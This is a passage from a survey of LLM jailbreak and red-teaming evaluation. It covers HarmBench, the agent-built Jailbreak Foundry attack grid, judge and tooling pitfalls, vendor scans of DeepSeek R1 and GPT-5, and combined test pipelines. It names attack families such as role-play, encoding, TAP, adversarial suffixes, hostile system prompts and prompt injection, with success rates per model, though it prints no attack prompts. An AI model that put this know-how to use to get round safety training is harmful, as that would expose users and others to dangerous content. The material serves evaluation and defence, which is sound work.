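Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, built an early grid of this kind after finding at least nine incompatible evaluation setups in previous papers on automated attacks. They tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours they wrote as targets for the attacks. Earlier work had neglected the maximum length of the target's answer, but changing it could shift the ASR by up to 30% with evaluators that match phrases, so they fixed it at 512 tokens. They also tried candidate judges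 on awkward cases, such as an answer that refuses and then complies, and many judges from earlier work did badly. No attack worked on every model, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

HarmBench dates from February 2024, so its published comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

### How Jailbreak Foundry turns papers into attacks

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to keep such grids up to date by automating how attacks are added. They released the system in February 2026 and presented it in July at ICML, a machine learning conference. The system has three parts.

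The first is a shared library that handles what most attacks need, such as model access, prompt formatting, caching and logging. Each attack becomes a small module with a standard interface. On average, 82.5% of the code behind an attack is shared.

The second part uses three AI agents to translate papers into modules. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper and writes a specification of the algorithm, prompts and default values. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) writes the module and tests it until it runs. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the code with the specification line by line, without running it, and returns it to the coder if anything is missing or different, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system then runs the module on the dataset and target from the original paper, with the same judge where feasible, and compares its success rate with the paper's. If the module's rate is more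 than ten percentage points lower, a longer-running agent gets one chance to find and fix the cause.

The third part, the evaluation harness, runs every finished attack on requests from AdvBench and scores the answers with the same GPT-4o judge and criteria.

### How close the copies came

Fang and colleagues reproduced 30 attacks from papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but that average is small because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The typical gap was a little under six points. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the published rate, and six missed it by more than ten. The gaps ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above.

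More than half of the reproduced rates are even-numbered whole percentages, which suggests that many runs used 50 requests. A rate of 80% measured on 50 requests has a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. A six-point gap is within that margin, but a close match is also fairly weak evidence that the copy is faithful.

The repair step is also one-sided, since it runs only when a copy is too weak. Six attacks went through it, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without the repairs, the overall average would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published rates. Copies that were too strong were left unchanged. SATA-MLM, which masks keywords in the request, rose from a published 68% to 88%, partly because the new module retries more reliably. The stronger copy is useful for testing a model, but a researcher who used it to rank published methods would be ranking a different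 attack.

The reproduced attacks succeeded more often when the agents had the original code. Fang and colleagues had usable code for 22 of the 30 attacks, and those reproductions averaged 2.0 points above the published rates. The eight that the agents built from the paper alone averaged 4.5 points below. The team built five attacks both with and without the code, and the mean ASR was 86.3% with it and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The biggest gain, 48.6 points, was for a multi-turn attack based on game-theory scenarios. Simple attacks gained about five points, since the paper already contained most of what the agents needed.

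Besides checking the success rates, the team compared four modules by hand with their original code and found no change in how any of the attacks worked.

### What the grid shows

Fang and colleagues classify each attack by how it searches for a prompt and how it disguises the harmful request. Sixteen of the 30 attacks build a single prompt in one pass. Five draw several variants and keep one that works, six refine the prompt using the target's answers, and three adapt using their own records without querying the target. The disguises include stories and role-play, encoded or scrambled text, formal structures such as code or database queries, and plain rewording.

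The grid has ten models. GPT-3.5-Turbo had a mean ASR of 78.8%, and every attack succeeded on it at least half the time. GPT-4o averaged 74.5% and GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean, at 9.1%. Half the attacks never worked on it, but one that hides the request behind several decoding steps succeeded 82% of the time, and another that presents it as a report succeeded 51% of the time. GPT-5.1's results were just as uneven, with six attacks at 0% and one at 94%.

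The best kind of disguise depended on the model. Formal structures did best overall, with a mean of 66.0%, and plain rewording did worst, at 39.3%. Formal structures reached 65.2% on GPT-5.1 but only 2.1% on GPT-OSS-120B.

These family averages cover few attacks, so one strong method can shift them. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many variants averaged 50.9%, and attacks that learn from the target's answers averaged 26.8%. The order is reversed on GPT-4, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence that the best search strategy depends on the model. But the reversal may be due to a single method, which has the model work on two tasks at once. Two of the five sampling attacks are versions of it, and they scored 94% and 90%. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly below the attacks that use feedback.

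Each attack in the grid also runs with the level of effort set in its original paper. Some attacks use far more tokens per request than others, so a higher ASR may partly reflect a larger budget. The team did not equalize budgets because that would have changed the attacks, and they chose to stay close to the papers.

### Success rates that change with the settings

The Foundry grid fixes the settings, but Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied some of them to see how much the results change. In *SoK* (short for systematization of knowledge, a type of survey in computer security), they ran 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, with 100 harmful requests and three automated judges. They treat every rate as a property of the whole combination of model, attack, defence, requests and judge.

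ABJ, one of the attacks the Foundry reproduced, uses a second model, the assistant, to disguise the request. Hong and colleagues ran ABJ against Qwen3-8B with four assistants, then gave the stored answers to the HarmBench classifier twice, once with the original request and once with the full attack prompt.

| Assistant model | Judge that reads only the answer | HarmBench classifier with the original request | HarmBench classifier with the attack prompt |
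|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 61.0% | 18.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 6.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 3.0% | 83.0% |

Vicuna-13B, an old open model with little refusal training, was the best assistant because it never refused. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 refused 12% and 14% of the time. The assistants also succeeded on different requests, and at least one of the four succeeded on 88% of requests. The Foundry's copy of ABJ uses GPT-4o-mini because the provider of the original assistant was unavailable. It came within five points of the published rate on GPT-4o, but judging by the table, it may not come that close on every target.

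The columns differ even more than the rows. When the classifier is given the attack prompt, it may be reacting to the prompt rather than the answer. When it is given the original request, it may miss an answer that addresses a disguised version of that request. Hong and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so we can't tell from their study which column is closest to the truth.

They also found that leaving out one method can reverse a ranking of attack families. Attacks that use a language model to search for prompts led by 3.9 points on the open models but trailed by 2.0 points without GPTFUZZER, one of the five methods in the group.

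A small model can look safer under attack than it is because it is bad at following complicated instructions. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the requests when they weren't disguised, but to only 24.8% on average under 16 attacks. In some cases it answered the plain request but couldn't make sense of the encoded version. The Foundry grid has no column for undisguised requests, which would reveal this.

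Defences need a similar baseline. On the six models reached through a public interface, a simple output filter cut the ASR from 26.5% to 2.7%, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 60.6 points. The filter would score highly on a test that sends only attacks, because such a test would not measure the lost accuracy.

Mistakes in the code can also change the results. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox from the Technical University of Munich with 12 attacks and 13 judges. Its developers corrected errors they found in existing tools. One error affects attacks such as GCG, which search over tokens. Some token sequences can't arise from any typed text, so an attacker using an ordinary chat interface can't send them. Earlier tools checked for such sequences in the suffix alone and missed cases where tokens at its edge merge with the text beside it. The stricter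 check removed about 2% more candidates, but the problem affected 94% of 3,000 GCG runs.

This and other fixes to how the tools split and format text raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights and requests. The developers' example is a 7B Llama 2 model. Zou and colleagues had far more success with GCG on the Llama 2 family than Wan and colleagues did, and implementation errors may explain some of that gap.

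A second problem affects anyone who runs a model locally and sends it prompts in batches, as a large scan usually does. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software's 256-token answers to batched prompts matched its answers to the same prompts sent singly only 19% of the time, even at temperature zero. The corrected version matched 71% of the time. Changing only the batch size can therefore change the answers a scan gets.

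### Grids and scanners have different aims

A researcher can use a grid to rank attacks or models because its rates share the same requests and judge. Every cell in the Foundry grid measures how often a model complies with harmful requests from the user. A model could score 0% in all 30 columns and still fail in other ways, for instance by obeying instructions hidden in a web page. HarmBench is somewhat broader, with copyrighted text and images, but it also concentrates on harmful requests from the user.

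A scanner such as garak tests for those other failures, but its rates aren't comparable in this way because each probe has its own prompts and detector. Hong and colleagues list garak and PyRIT among toolkits that lack explicit controls to keep the samples, model settings and assistant the same across attacks. Lacking these controls is a serious fault when ranking, but matters much less when searching for failures.

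The grid results can help a tester judge how many jailbreaks a scan needs. Only two of the 30 attacks succeeded more than half the time on GPT-OSS-120B. A scanner that ran five of the 30, picked at random, would have a 69% chance of missing both, in which case the model would probably look very safe. Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set of attacks over a single representative one, but a small set could easily miss the few attacks that work well on a model like this.

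### The delay between publication and inclusion

A scanner or grid can only include an attack after somebody has implemented it. Fang and colleagues say hand-maintained frameworks add attacks weeks or months after publication, but they give no measurements. garak's default Auditor scan still includes GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, which all date from 2023, though some of garak's other prompts are newer. These dates don't show how long the attacks took to be added.

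The Foundry greatly shortens the implementation step. Its agents took 28.2 minutes per attack on average, and between 3 and 96 minutes overall, not counting the final run that compares the copy with the published result. In a sample of 12 attacks, they used about 3.9 million tokens per attack, most of them cached and therefore cheaper.

Finding the papers also adds to the delay. The project's page for *Jailbreak Foundry* describes a pipeline that searches a preprint server for new jailbreak papers, by default from the last 14 days, then selects the practical ones, implements them and tests them. If a team ran it every two weeks, most suitable attacks could enter the grid within about two weeks of publication. This is an estimate from the design, since the project's team hasn't published actual delays. The 30 attacks in the paper don't show the delay either, because half were at least ten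 months old when the system came out. Researchers can also submit their own attacks to a public leaderboard, according to Fang and colleagues.

Many attacks fall outside this process. The Foundry doesn't yet support attacks that need access to a model's internals, such as GCG, or attacks that use images. An attack that doesn't fit the shared library still needs an engineer. All 30 reproductions came from papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, a similar collection, so the team had a published rate to check each one against. Jailbreaks that circulate only on forums have no paper for the agents to read. To run a Foundry module in garak, somebody still has to write a probe and choose a detector.

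A poor translation can also mislead, because a broken attack looks the same in the grid as a model that resists it. When the team replaced the planner with Kimi-K2.5, another language model, the success rate of the copied game-theory attack fell from 100% to 46%. With no planner, the rate was 94%, so Kimi-K2.5's plan was worse than no plan. Comparing the copy's rate with the published one should catch most such failures, if the paper reports a rate on a target that is still available.

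The agents also read papers and code from strangers, which could contain hidden instructions meant to influence them. Fang and colleagues leave stronger protection against this to future work. They also acknowledge that their system makes published attacks easier for anyone to run, so it shortens the delay for attackers as well as testers.

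## Assessments of particular models: reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5

Every model in the Foundry grid faces one class of attack, the jailbreak. Other testers run a broad scan on one or a few models and publish the results, often within days of a well-known release. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and at least five teams published tests of it in the next six months. OpenAI's GPT-5 received similar attention in August 2025. Most of the testers sell security products. Newer models have since replaced both, but these assessments show how a model can have a reassuring average score and still have a serious weakness.

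### Reasoning models compared with their counterparts

R1 is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps could help a model recognise a trick, or give an attacker more to manipulate. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) used garak to compare three reasoning models with three similar models that don't reason this way. The pairs were R1 and DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Galinkin works at NVIDIA and helped write garak, and so had an interest in both the scanner and one of the models.

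The team ran 35 probes in seven categories and sampled each probe three times per model. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 42.5% for the reasoning models and 45.5% for the others. The reasoning model had the lower rate in the DeepSeek pair (34.9% against 39.1%) and in the Llama pair (53.5% against 58.6%), while both Qwen models were at about 39%. The differences by category are much larger than the differences between these averages.

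| Attack category | Probes | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks (DAN) | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Malware requests | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Cross-site scripting | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Automatically refined jailbreaks (TAP) | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
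| Published average | 35 | 45.5% | 42.5% |

The cross-site scripting probes test whether the model will write web code that could send a user's data to an attacker. If each category is weighted by its number of probes, these four probes account for nearly all of the reasoning models' advantage, because the differences in the other six categories cancel almost exactly. The reasoning models did worse in four categories, which contain 21 of the 35 probes.

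### How the weighting changes the ranking

Weighting each category by its number of probes gives averages within three points of the published ones for all six models. Nearly half of each published average therefore comes from the 17 DAN probes, several of which are successive versions of one role-play prompt. The next table compares the published averages with an unweighted mean of the seven category rates.

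| Model | Published average ASR | Mean of the seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.1% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 34.9% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 39.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Super-49B (reasoning) | 53.5% | 39.1% |

R1 is four points safer than V3 by the published average but more than eight points less safe by the category mean. Switching from the published average to the category mean also moves Nemotron from the weakest of the three reasoning models to the strongest. Its DAN rate of 65.9% dominates its published average, but DAN is only one of seven categories in the category mean.

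The category mean isn't clearly better, because it gives a seventh of the score to a single TAP probe. The six models' TAP rates are 3.7%, 25.9%, 40.7%, 48.1%, 81.5% and 81.5%. All are multiples of 1/27, so the probe probably had nine prompts with three answers each. R1's 81.5% would then be 22 successes in 27, so at least eight of the nine prompts worked at least once. V3's 3.7% would be a single success. These results show that R1 and V3 respond differently to these prompts, but nine prompts are a small basis for a seventh of a safety score.

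The TAP result may also be a poor measure of TAP itself, because the test's nine prompts with three answers each are consistent with garak's cached version of the attack. If the test used that version, it did not adapt the prompts to R1, and an attacker who ran TAP in full might well have done better against all six models, including V3.

### Whether reasoning caused the differences

The reasoning model was safer in all three pairs in only two categories, malware requests and cross-site scripting. In the TAP category, the attack success rate rose from 3.7% for the conventional model to 81.5% for the reasoning model in the DeepSeek pair and doubled to 81.5% in the Qwen pair, but fell from 48.1% to 25.9% in the Llama pair. Adversarial suffixes similarly never worked on V3 or Qwen2.5-Coder but worked more than 40% of the time on R1 and QwQ, whereas they worked 23.1% of the time on Llama 3.3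 and never on Nemotron. An average over these three reasoning models is therefore a poor predictor of how another would behave.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may try to make sense of a nonsensical suffix, and that TAP may exploit the reasoning itself. Their experiment doesn't test either explanation, and it doesn't isolate reasoning, since the models in a pair differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-Coder is a specialist programming model, which might explain some of its 88.6% on malware requests. Nemotron is smaller than Llama 3.3, and a different company did its later training.

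Scoring could also produce some of the pattern. R1 prints its reasoning before its answer, and Krishna and colleagues don't say whether garak's detectors read that text or how long an answer could be. If the scan cut answers off while the model was still reasoning, a detector looking for web code would find none, and the model would look safe from cross-site scripting. A detector that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success would make the same model look vulnerable to TAP and suffixes. R1 and QwQ have roughly this profile. Cut-off answers can't explain the whole pattern, because Nemotron doesn't fit it and R1 still failed 64.2% of the malware tests. Checking stored answers would quickly show whether they explain part of it.

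Another reason to doubt the malware rates is that garak's evaluator for malware requests was among the least accurate that Erez and colleagues later tested. Krishna and colleagues describe their criterion as strict, counting only full compliance as success, but the scanner applied it, and they report no manual check of its results.

Trend Micro, a security company, also ran garak on the full version of R1. According to its *利用 DeepSeek-R1 的漏洞* ("Exploiting DeepSeek-R1"), showing users the reasoning made it easier to get unsafe output and steal sensitive data. The company recommends removing the reasoning from the text that chatbots display, which is easy to do and doesn't require changing the model.

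### Fujitsu's assessment of DeepSeek R1

Fujitsu published its own assessment of DeepSeek in two parts, on 28 February and 3 March 2025. It used the commercial scanner that it was developing alongside its research on open-source ones. By July, the scanner had more than 7,700 attack prompts of 25 types, an average of about 300 per type, which is far more than the 40 or so that a small broad scan can run. Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails* describes the scanner as a combination of the company's own technology and open-source software, so some of its attacks may also be in tools such as garak.

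According to TechRepublic, Fujitsu compared R1 with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3-Small 7B and Gemma 7B. Fujitsu sorted the results into four families: data leakage; malicious code and content; filter evasion and model exploitation; and prompt injection. Attacks on R1 had a low success rate overall, but R1 was much weaker against requests for malware and for phishing or spam messages.

*生成AI時代の新たなリスクに対応する“AIトラストとセキュリティ”技術* (Kojima, 2025), a talk on AI trust and security by a Fujitsu research director, gives the same result and adds that R1 was especially good at writing code without security flaws. This strength may help explain the low average, because it would make R1 look more resistant to attack if Fujitsu's average includes insecure-code tests like CyberSecEval's.

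A few weak types hardly affect an average over 25. For example, a hypothetical model that fails 90% of the malware and phishing tests and 10% of the tests in each of the other 23 types has a mean ASR of 16.4%, the same as a model that fails 16.4% of the tests in every type. A criminal who wants phishing messages would find the first model far more useful, and a company whose customers never ask for code or emails might reasonably prefer it.

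The secure-code result also depends on the content of the requests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* connects flaws in R1's code to politically sensitive material in the request. A scan that used only neutral programming tasks would miss this, however many it ran.

The second part of Fujitsu's assessment compared R1 with GPT-4o and Mistral in two experiments. One tested attacks on applications that look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, before the model answers. When the attacker added or deleted entries in the graph, R1's accuracy fell the most. The other tested a Fujitsu filter that extracts a prompt's structure and intent to decide whether it is an attack. The filter helped R1 the most.

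Finding that a model is safe on average but has specific gaps suits Fujitsu's business, because it gives the model's users a reason to buy Fujitsu's guardrail, which blocks hostile prompts before they reach the model. Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025) explains that its scanner's findings can go straight to the guardrail. The TechRepublic article warns that general success rates can mislead, then invites readers to request a demonstration from Fujitsu. The warning is sound, as the reasoning-model study shows, but the company would have had little reason to publicise a scan that found no gaps.

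### Which model called R1

The name "DeepSeek R1" can mean very different models. The full version has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. CrowdStrike points out that people also use the name for several much smaller distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training other developers' small models on answers from the full R1. A distilled model may imitate R1's way of reasoning but probably keeps some of the original small model's refusal behaviour, which the extra training may have weakened. Test results for a distilled model are therefore weak evidence about the full R1, and vice versa.

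Kojima labels the model in the second part of Fujitsu's assessment "R1 (7B)", so it was a distilled model. He labels the model in the first part only "DeepSeek". Three of the four models that Fujitsu compared it with have 7 or 8 billion parameters, which suggests that it was also a distilled R1, but this is a guess. The finding that R1 is robust on average might not apply to the full model.

Krishna and colleagues list the full version, as does Trend Micro. The number of parameters is worth checking before comparing any other test with theirs.

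### Other results for R1

Several other teams tested R1 in early 2025, and their headline numbers hardly resemble Fujitsu's.

*Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports that all 50 jailbreak prompts worked against DeepSeek R1 in a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The sample is small, but 50 successes in 50 tries put the true rate for prompts of that kind above about 94%, with 95% confidence. Qualys (2025), which sells the scanner TotalAI, ran 891 tests on R1 in 16 categories. R1 did best on sexual content and worst on misalignment.

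AppSOC, another security vendor, gave R1 an overall risk score of 8.3 out of 10. The model it tested was apparently also distilled. NuSummit's *Evaluating AI Security* lists the failure rates in AppSOC's tests as 93% for malware, 91% for jailbreaks, 86% for prompt injection, 81% for hallucination, 72% for supply chain risks and 68% for toxicity. HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws* gives the average of the six rates as 81.8%.

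But AppSOC tested more than six categories. An article that AppSOC reproduces gives a failure rate of 1.4% for leaks of training data and a median of about 46%. Adding the training data result to HotHardware's six lowers the mean from 81.8% to 70.3%, and adding the rest would presumably lower it further. HotHardware calculated its mean correctly but presented the worst results as if they were the full profile.

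The security company WithSecure tested models only for prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* reports that R1 came 17th of 19 models when it ran alone, and 16th when the application added explicit rules and markers to separate data from instructions. These measures cut R1's ASR from 77% to 55% and that of OpenAI's o1-preview from 27% to zero. The same precautions can thus be enough for one model but not for another, which testing the models alone wouldn't have revealed.

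| Tester | Tests | Share of tests that R1 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | 35 garak probes in seven categories | 34.9% |
| WithSecure | Prompt injection, with rules and data markers | 55% |
| Qualys | 891 tests in 16 categories | 61% |
| WithSecure | Prompt injection, model alone | 77% |
| AppSOC | The six categories that HotHardware averaged | 81.8% |
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | 50 jailbreak prompts | 100% |

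These figures don't contradict one another, because they come from different attacks and evaluators, and sometimes from different models. But they aren't enough to establish how safe R1 was in general. Fujitsu's summary alone would have left a buyer with the opposite impression from Cisco's alone.

The testers agree better on particular weaknesses. Malware requests were R1's second-worst category in the reasoning-model study, the worst of the six in AppSOC's, and one of the two weaknesses that Fujitsu singled out. This finding deserves more trust than any of the averages because it held across different testers, prompts and perhaps model sizes. The profiles can't establish whether R1 was unusual in this respect. V3, which doesn't reason, failed 89.5% of garak's malware tests, compared with R1's 64.2%.

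### Promptfoo's report on GPT-5

Promptfoo, the company behind the open-source testing tool of the same name, publishes reports on new models that also advertise its software. Promptfoo (2025) tested GPT-5 with more than 1,600 probes in 39 categories, grouped under security and access, legal compliance, harm to users, and brand damage. The assessment is much broader than a jailbreak grid, with separate categories that test whether the model makes contractual commitments its operator never authorised, leaks training data when prompted with repetition, or invents facts.

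Some categories are subjects, such as explosives or explicit sexual content. Others are techniques, such as ASCII smuggling, which hides instructions in characters people can't see. Others are collections of prompts, such as BeaverTails, a dataset of malicious requests. A failure on an explosives request could fall under any of the three, depending on how the tester classified it.

The headline figure is 77.2%, which is most naturally the share of tests that GPT-5 passed. It would correspond to an ASR of 22.8%. The categories cover almost the whole range:

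| Category | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| ASCII smuggling | 100% |
| BeaverTails | 100% |
| Violations of intellectual property | 97.78% |
| Prompt injections from "Pliny", a pseudonymous jailbreaker | 40% |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 37.78% |
| Improvised explosives | 37.78% |

All six rates are multiples of 1/45, so each category probably had 45 tests. GPT-5 would then have passed 17 of the 45 on explosives, which gives a 95% interval of about 25% to 52% for its pass rate. Even 52% would be a bad result for this subject. A model that passes all 45 tests in a category could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

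If the categories are all about the same size, averaging their scores and pooling the tests give nearly the same number, so Promptfoo avoids the problem that distorted garak's results for Command R. A reader can still learn little about the worst categories from the headline score. If GPT-5 had passed every test in the explosives and weapons of mass destruction categories, the headline score would have risen from 77.2% to about 80.4%. An improvement of the same size in two harmless categories would have had the same effect.

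### Severity and the mapping to published lists

Severity ratings could correct for this by showing which failures matter most. Promptfoo reports 3 critical, 5 high, 15 medium and 16 low severity "findings" for GPT-5, which add up to 39, the number of categories. The findings therefore include categories that GPT-5 passed, possibly with a perfect score, and the severity seems to grade how serious a failure in that category would be rather than how badly GPT-5 did.

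"3 critical findings" probably means that three of the tests concern critical subjects, though many readers will take it to mean three serious vulnerabilities, as it would in an ordinary security report. On this reading, a model would have 3 critical findings whether it passed or failed all 1,600 probes. To set priorities, a developer needs both the severity and the pass rate. A critical category with a 38% pass rate should come before a low-severity category with the same rate, and a critical category at 100% needs no work until the next version of the model.

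Promptfoo also maps its results to two public lists, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Promptfoo reports four findings under these lists and concludes that GPT-5 has no critical vulnerabilities, although it counts three critical findings elsewhere. Under ATLAS, it rates jailbreaking as a high-severity concern.

A mapping of this kind labels each test but adds no evidence about the model. The choice of list can still change the summary, as with the groups in garak's report. In its R1 study, Trend Micro files prompt injection and jailbreaks under one OWASP entry but two ATLAS entries, so a model that fails both tests has one problem under OWASP and two under ATLAS. Model theft has only an ATLAS entry in that study.

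The mapped summary may omit some failures. OWASP's list covers risks in deployed applications, and ATLAS covers attackers' techniques. Instructions for making a bomb fit neither, though someone may use a jailbreak to obtain them. This could be why GPT-5's two weakest categories didn't produce a critical vulnerability in the summary. A company that reads only the summary, perhaps because its auditors ask for OWASP results, could miss the worst numbers in the report.

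CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft both presented GPT-5 as one of their safest models, while the red-teaming company SPLX called its performance "terrible". SPLX also sells testing, so both sides have a commercial interest. Promptfoo's results could support either description, since GPT-5 had a perfect score against hidden instructions but a failure rate above 60% on explosives.

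Promptfoo publishes reports in the same format on other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released two days before GPT-5, and its site lets readers compare the models category by category. This comparison is more useful than the headline result for someone choosing between two models, provided that both received the same prompts and the same evaluators scored their answers. In a category of 45 tests, the gap between two models must be about 20 percentage points to clearly exceed sampling error, and across 39 categories, one or two gaps of that size could appear by chance.

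## Several tools joined in one pipeline

The published tests of R1 used different tools, settings and sometimes models, so nobody could combine their results. A team that runs several tools on its own model can avoid much of this trouble by deciding beforehand how to combine the results. Four recent systems do part of the work of joining tools. BlackIce installs many tools side by side, and Red Hat has built a managed service around garak. The security company Dreadnode has an agent that picks the attacks, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard tests both a model and the software around it.

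### BlackIce: fourteen tools in one container

Testing tools often can't share a software environment because one tool needs a version of a library that breaks another. *BLACKICE* (Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald, 2025) describes how Databricks' AI red team worked around this. The team put 14 open-source tools, at fixed versions, in a container image, which is a package of programs and libraries that runs the same way on a laptop or in the cloud. They patterned it after Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testers' usual tools installed.

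To choose the tools, the team first listed the main threats from red-teaming guides published by large companies. It then read system cards, in which developers describe their own tests of a model, and the results of public competitions in attacking models. With that list and advice from practitioners, it picked widely used tools that together covered the threats, without using scoring accuracy as a criterion.

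BlackIce's 14 tools include garak, PyRIT, Giskard, CyberSecEval and Promptfoo, but several of the others don't attack language models. Evaluation Harness runs more than 60 academic benchmarks of skills such as mathematics. Fickling searches saved Python files for malicious code, and CleverHans and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox attack older kinds of machine learning models, such as image classifiers. Perhaps seven of the 14 tools can test whether a chatbot resists jailbreaks.

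Kaplan and colleagues sort the tools into "static" ones, which run from the command line, and "dynamic" ones, which also let the tester write custom attacks in Python. These labels don't describe how a tool writes its attacks. Each static tool has its own isolated environment and a short wrapper script, which lets the tester start the tool with the right libraries by typing one command. The dynamic tools share the container's main Python environment, where a single requirements file reconciles their versions.

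The team made some exceptions to this sorting. Giskard had no command line, so the team wrote one and treated it as static. CleverHans, IBM's toolbox and EasyEdit, which alters facts stored in a model, should be dynamic, but their old libraries conflict with PyRIT's, so the team isolated them too. That leaves three tools in the shared environment and 11 in separate ones. Kaplan and colleagues complain that separate environments stop tools from working together, and this is still true for most of the collection. Testers can start garak and read its report file from a program, but they have to write that program themselves.

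Users can also patch a tool before the container installs it, for instance to add support for a model. A patch could make CyberSecEval send the target a system prompt that emphasizes security (a system prompt is the standing instructions that precede a user's message). That would change the target as well as the tool, so the published results should include the patch.

The team mapped the collection's capabilities to two lists of risks, MITRE ATLAS and Databricks' own AI Security Framework. ATLAS gives every technique a code.

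| What BlackIce can test | MITRE ATLAS | Databricks framework |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | AML.T0051 prompt injection, AML.T0054 jailbreak, AML.T0056 system prompt extraction | 9.1 prompt injection, 9.12 jailbreak |
| Indirect prompt injection | AML.T0051, indirect form | 9.9 input resource control |
| Data leakage | AML.T0057 | 10.6 sensitive output |
| Hallucination | AML.T0062 | 9.8 hallucinations |
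| Evasion of classical models | AML.T0015, AML.T0043 | 10.5 black-box attacks |
| Malicious files and dependencies | AML.T0010, AML.T0011 | 7.3 supply chain |

Codes like these let users group results from tools with different vocabularies under the same categories. The BlackIce table can't yet be used this way because it maps the collection as a whole, not the individual tests. It shows that at least one tool in the container tests for data leakage, but not which one, how many prompts it uses or how well it works. BlackIce also does nothing further once the tools have run, so each tool leaves a separate report with its own format and verdicts.

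### Red Hat's service: one garak job from start to finish

Red Hat offers garak as a managed job on OpenShift AI, its platform for running models. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* labels the service a Technology Preview, which the company doesn't recommend for production use. The service has only one scanner, but the user chooses separate models for writing requests, attacking and judging.

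The user starts a job by writing a configuration file with the addresses of the target, the model that will write the test requests, and the model that will judge the answers. The target can be a bare model or a model behind its filters. Red Hat advises using a judge other than the target. The user submits the file to EvalHub, which manages evaluation jobs. EvalHub passes it to Kubeflow Pipelines, which runs the stages in order on a cluster of machines.

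In the first stage, the prompt-writing model produces harmful requests in eight default categories, such as fraud, violence and malware, and varies the supposed user's region, background and writing style. By default, each category is copied 30 times, which probably gives about 30 requests per category. If none of the 30 succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

An organisation can add its own categories by writing a name and a description for each. In one of Red Hat's examples, a bank doesn't want its chatbot to give investment advice. Custom categories partly solve the problem of the banking chatbot, whose rules no general list contains. The description needs care, though, because the job treats everything in it as something the target should refuse. Another category in the same example covers customers who want to report suspicious transactions. If a bank wanted its chatbot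 to help those customers, the job would record each helpful answer as a failure.

The service then sends every request to the target unmodified. Requests that the target refuses go on to a series of attacks, in a fixed order:

1. hostile system prompts that replace the target's own
2. the same system prompts with altered wording in the request, the system prompt or both
3. translation into another language, Chinese by default, with the answers translated back for the judge
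4. TAP, in which an attacker LLM keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers

Once an attack succeeds on a request, the service skips the remaining attacks in the series for that request. The judge labels each answer as complied, rejected, alternative (a redirection or partial answer) or other, and by default a label needs at least 70% confidence. If the target returns a technical error, the service records a rejection without running the judge, so a crash or an overloaded server would make the target look safer.

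The main figure in the report is the share of requests that got a harmful answer at any stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that a job has 240 requests. The target complies with 24 without any attack. Hostile system prompts then succeed on 108 of the remaining 216, translation on 27 of the remaining 108, and TAP on 27 of the remaining 81. That makes 186 of 240, an ASR of 77.5%. Dividing the 186 successes by the 645 requests sent across all stages would give 29%.

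The order saves money, since the most expensive attack runs on only 81 requests. It also makes the rates for individual attacks hard to compare, because TAP's 33% comes only from requests on which every other attack had failed, while the system prompts' 50% does not. If the developer then blocks hostile system prompts, they can't tell from the report how many of those 108 requests would have succeeded through translation anyway. The first attack is also unrealistic for many applications, because ordinary chatbot users can't replace the system prompt.

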